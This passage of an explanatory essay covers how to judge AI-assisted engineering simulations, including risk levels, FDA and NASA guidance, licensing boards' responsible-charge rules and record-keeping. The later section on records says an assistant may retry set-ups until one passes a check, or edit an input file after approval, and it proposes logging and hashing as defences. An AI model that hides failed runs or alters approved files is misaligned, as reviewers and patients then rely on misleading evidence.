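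5. Combine influence and consequence into a level of risk, and use it to decide how much evidence the simulation needs.

The evidence covers 13 factors, including the mesh, the material data, the comparison with measurements, and how closely those measurements resemble the intended use. One factor, "use error", covers mistakes by the person who sets up and runs the software. ASME's example scale for it starts with no checking, followed by a check by the person who ran the simulation, then a check by a colleague, then repeating the important simulations. An assistant's silent errors fit best under this factor, although ASME wrote the standard with human users in mind.

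The team proposes how much evidence each factor needs and gives its reasons, since ASME does not set fixed evidence for each level of risk. For a medical device, the FDA then decides whether it agrees.

### One simulation used for two decisions

Suppose a company is designing the metal stem of an artificial hip. An assistant sets up a simulation that applies a load of 2,300 newtons to the stem. The alloy can withstand a stress of 500 MPa for millions of walking steps. The highest stress in the simulation is 400 MPa for shape A, 440 for shape B and 520 for shape C. These numbers are invented.

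The company first uses the simulation to choose which shape to build and test in the laboratory. Later it uses the same simulation as its main evidence that the stem will not break in a patient. The second use is a deliberately extreme example, because companies normally run a fatigue test as well.

| | Choosing a shape to build | Main evidence for the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Model influence | High, since nothing else ranks the shapes | High, since no test of the finished stem backs it up |
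| Decision consequence | Low: a wasted prototype | High: a broken implant and another operation |
| Mesh | Error small compared with the 10 percent gap between A and B | Full refinement study, with an error band on the 400 MPa |
| Set-up | The operator checks the load, supports and material | An independent reviewer reads the whole file, and someone else rebuilds the model |
| Material data | Handbook values | Fatigue tests on the alloy as the company machines it |
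| Measurements | None yet | Strains measured on real stems of several sizes, under several loads |
| Relevance to patients | Left until later | Reasons why the simulated load represents what patients do |

Now suppose the assistant had entered 1,725 newtons instead of 2,300. Stress is proportional to load in this model, so all three results are 25 percent too low. The ranking stays the same, and the company still builds the best shape. The prototype cracks in the laboratory, which costs the company a few weeks. In the second use, the real stress in shape A is

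400 × 2,300 / 1,725 ≈ 533 MPa

This is above the limit, and there is no laboratory test to expose the mistake before patients receive the implant.

A different error could matter only for the first decision. If a coarse mesh smoothed out a tight curve in shape A, the real stress there might be 460 MPa. Shape B would then have been the better choice, but shape A would still be below the limit. So a team that reuses a simulation for a new decision has to ask again which errors would change that decision, even if it has already called the simulation "validated".

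In a common use between these two, a company simulates every size of an implant and tests only the one with the highest simulated stress. The test reduces the simulation's influence, but if the simulation picks the wrong size, the weakest one would go untested.

Using an assistant changes how likely the various use errors are, but not the influence or the consequence. It therefore changes how much checking it takes to reach the same level of confidence.

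### What regulators and NASA require in late 2026

The FDA's 2023 guidance applies to models based on physics or known mechanisms. It does not cover standalone machine-learning models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* explains. A stress simulation is still physics-based when an AI assistant writes its input file, so the guidance covers AI-generated set-ups by extension.

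The FDA also issued draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs and biological products. It uses context of use, model influence and decision consequence too, but applies them to AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover medical devices such as the hip stem. Its method is useful, again by extension, for an assistant that sets up a simulation of how a drug spreads through the body.

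NASA's standard contains 43 requirements, which bind a project only if its directives cite the standard. They apply to every kind of simulation, however it was set up. The team must assess the simulation and report the assessment to whoever makes the decision, but NASA sets no minimum level of credibility. If the team uses the simulation outside its verified and validated range, the results must carry a warning that describes the exceeded limit and the likely effect.

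NASA comes closest to addressing assistants directly in its February 2026 handbook for applying the standard. The handbook lists AI that produces inputs for a simulation and AI that automates a step of the work, and NASA wants assessments to address how either could affect credibility. But the handbook also describes generative AI tools as outside its scope, and NASA expects its processes to be less applicable to chatbots. An assistant that uses a language model to set up simulations is both a generative AI tool and AI that produces inputs. The safer reading is that any tool that chooses boundary conditions needs assessing, because its choices affect the predicted result.

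### Responsible charge

Engineering licensing boards address AI-produced work more directly, though they rarely mention simulation. In the United States, licensed engineers may put their seal on a document only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work, meaning they directed it and had the authority to change or reject it.

The NSPE's ethics board applied this idea to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In that case, an experienced engineer used an unfamiliar AI tool to draft plans for changes to a groundwater system, looked them over briefly and sealed them. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board found it unethical to seal the plans without having been in responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of AI as such. Under the NSPE's definition, someone who only reviews documents after others have prepared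 them, without taking part in the design, is not in responsible charge.

An expert who first sees a simulation in the final report would fail this test, however carefully they read the report. Anyone who signs for the result should help write the specification and be able to change the set-up before the simulation runs.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors goes further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), which require licensees to be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. For a simulation, this presumably means being able to build and run the model themselves, since nobody could solve a large mesh by hand. Young engineers will find this requirement harder to meet if they learn to set up simulations only with an assistant. The board also advises against using AI on projects outside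 an engineer's established competence, so the newcomer who simulated graphene growth would not have been qualified to seal that work.

NCEES, the national council of American licensing boards, adopted a similar position in 2025. Under it, engineers keep ultimate responsibility, must not use AI to practise outside their competence, and must check its output independently. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent this position to its licensees with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). In the letter, the board mentions a noticeable increase in AI-generated plans and technical analyses, which would include simulations, and explains that the position is not part of Idaho's law or rules.

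Other boards have issued advice. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors approved its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) after many engineers asked how AI fitted its rules. In Canada, Alberta's regulator, APEGA, reminds engineers in its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that their existing duties still apply when they use AI. Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, PEGNL, gives examples of appropriate and inappropriate use in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026).

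Many American states, however, let engineers work on their employer's own products without a licence, so the heater simulation might not need a seal. The company would still be liable for a dangerous heater, but no licensing rule would require a particular engineer to answer for the simulation.

### What journals require

Scientific journals have rules specifically about AI, mainly on authorship and disclosure. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, advised against listing chatbots as authors because a chatbot cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity. Nature adopted a similar rule that year. The committee also wants authors to disclose how they used AI, and to describe in the methods section any use of it for data collection or analysis.

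By the same logic, an AI-generated set-up belongs in the methods section. But readers learn almost nothing about whether the boundary conditions are right from "we used an AI assistant to prepare the simulations". The input files would be far more useful. The NSPE's ethics board found that engineers have no general duty to tell a client about AI use, but it encourages them to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

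### Does a signature only move the blame?

Critics of such rules can object that a signature doesn't make a simulation any safer if the signer can't really check the work. Suppose a company has one engineer sign 300 AI-generated set-ups a month. She has about half an hour for each, and some involve physics she never studied. When one fails, the company and the software maker can both point to her signature, so she takes the blame even though she has the least control over the arrangement.

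Defenders reply that someone who has to answer for a result has a reason to check it. The rule for delegating, applied to her own costs, shows when this works. Suppose 5 percent of set-ups are wrong, and an extra hour of review raises the share she catches from 20 to 60 percent. If a missed error costs her L, the extra hour saves her on average

0.05 × (0.60 − 0.20) × L = 0.02 L

The hour is worth it to her if L is more than 50 hours of her time. Professional penalties can easily exceed that. North Carolina's board can restrict an engineer's area of practice or require extra education and re-examination, according to training slides from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026).

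But if she doesn't know the physics or can't open the files, an extra hour of checking won't lower her risk of a penalty. A harsher penalty would only make her less willing to sign.

Some experimental evidence supports the defenders. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The participants could check the aid against other instruments, though, so the experiment can't show that accountability helps people who are unable to check.

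The objection therefore holds against signatures that companies collect as a formality, but not against responsibility itself. Accountability can also make checking easier, since an engineer who must answer for a result has good grounds to demand more time, a measurement or a second build. This works only if she can refuse to sign without being punished.

It also helps if the signature covers a specific statement. For the heater, the signer could write, "I compared every boundary condition with the heater and the result with a measurement. I did not check the solver's code." Anyone who later wants to reuse the simulation can then see what still needs checking. If several people sign for different parts, each may assume that another has covered the gaps, so one person should still answer for whether the parts together provide enough evidence.

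For a batch of hundreds of low-risk simulations, someone can sign off on the process instead of each run, based on the process's measured error rate and a check of randomly sampled runs.

### Records that make later checking possible

Suppose a clip fails two years after the heater study, when the operator has left the company and the AI model is no longer available. Investigators can work out what happened only if the team kept good records.

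| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Whether a person chose a value or the assistant did |
| Versions of the AI model, its tools and the solver | Whether a known defect or a changed default affected the result |
| Complete input files, with all settings in force | What the computer actually solved |
| Assumption log | Which choices the assistant made knowingly, though not the defaults it inherited |
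| Source of each parameter | Whether a number came from a data sheet, a measurement or a guess |
| Failed and discarded runs, with warnings | Whether the reported result was one of many attempts |
| Review decisions | Who approved which version, what they checked and what they sent back |

Most of these records overlap with existing requirements. NASA requires records of a simulation's assumptions, its inputs and their sources, the reasons for the set-up, and any warning messages with their explanations. It also wants a record of each defect from discovery to resolution. NASA does not require technical reviews, but a team that holds them has to record the results. The North Carolina board adds assessments of the AI tools. A team is most likely to lose prompts and discarded attempts, because there was no reason to mention prompts in older procedures and people rarely keep discarded attempts.

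Saved prompts are no substitute for the input files, because a language model may write a different file when it receives the same prompt again. A team that saved only its prompts might never recover the simulation it ran.

Failed runs matter because an assistant can try again until something passes. Suppose a faulty set-up has a 10 percent chance of passing a check by luck, and the assistant tries twelve independent variants. The chance that at least one passes is

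1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72 percent

A reviewer who sees only the successful run would take it as good evidence. Ding and colleagues give several reasons why an AI-written paper may not contain a real discovery, and one is that its results may have been picked from many attempts. They also checked whether research systems disclose how they select results.

The approval also has to refer to the file that ran, since an assistant can change a number in it after the review. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes the text of a model rule under which a digital signature becomes invalid if any data in the document changes. A team can get the same protection for an input file by recording its cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents and that changes if even one character does. Before each run, ordinary code can compare the file's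 hash with the approved one and stop if they differ.

Software can save nearly all of this automatically, and keeping it takes little effort. Ding and colleagues point out that the "Robot Scientist", which ran yeast experiments about two decades ago, already logged its hypotheses and where they came from in a machine-readable form. But software can't record why a person accepted a doubtful value, so the reviewer has to write that down at the time. One sentence is usually enough, such as "Used 2,300 N because the test standard specifies it; heavier patients not covered."
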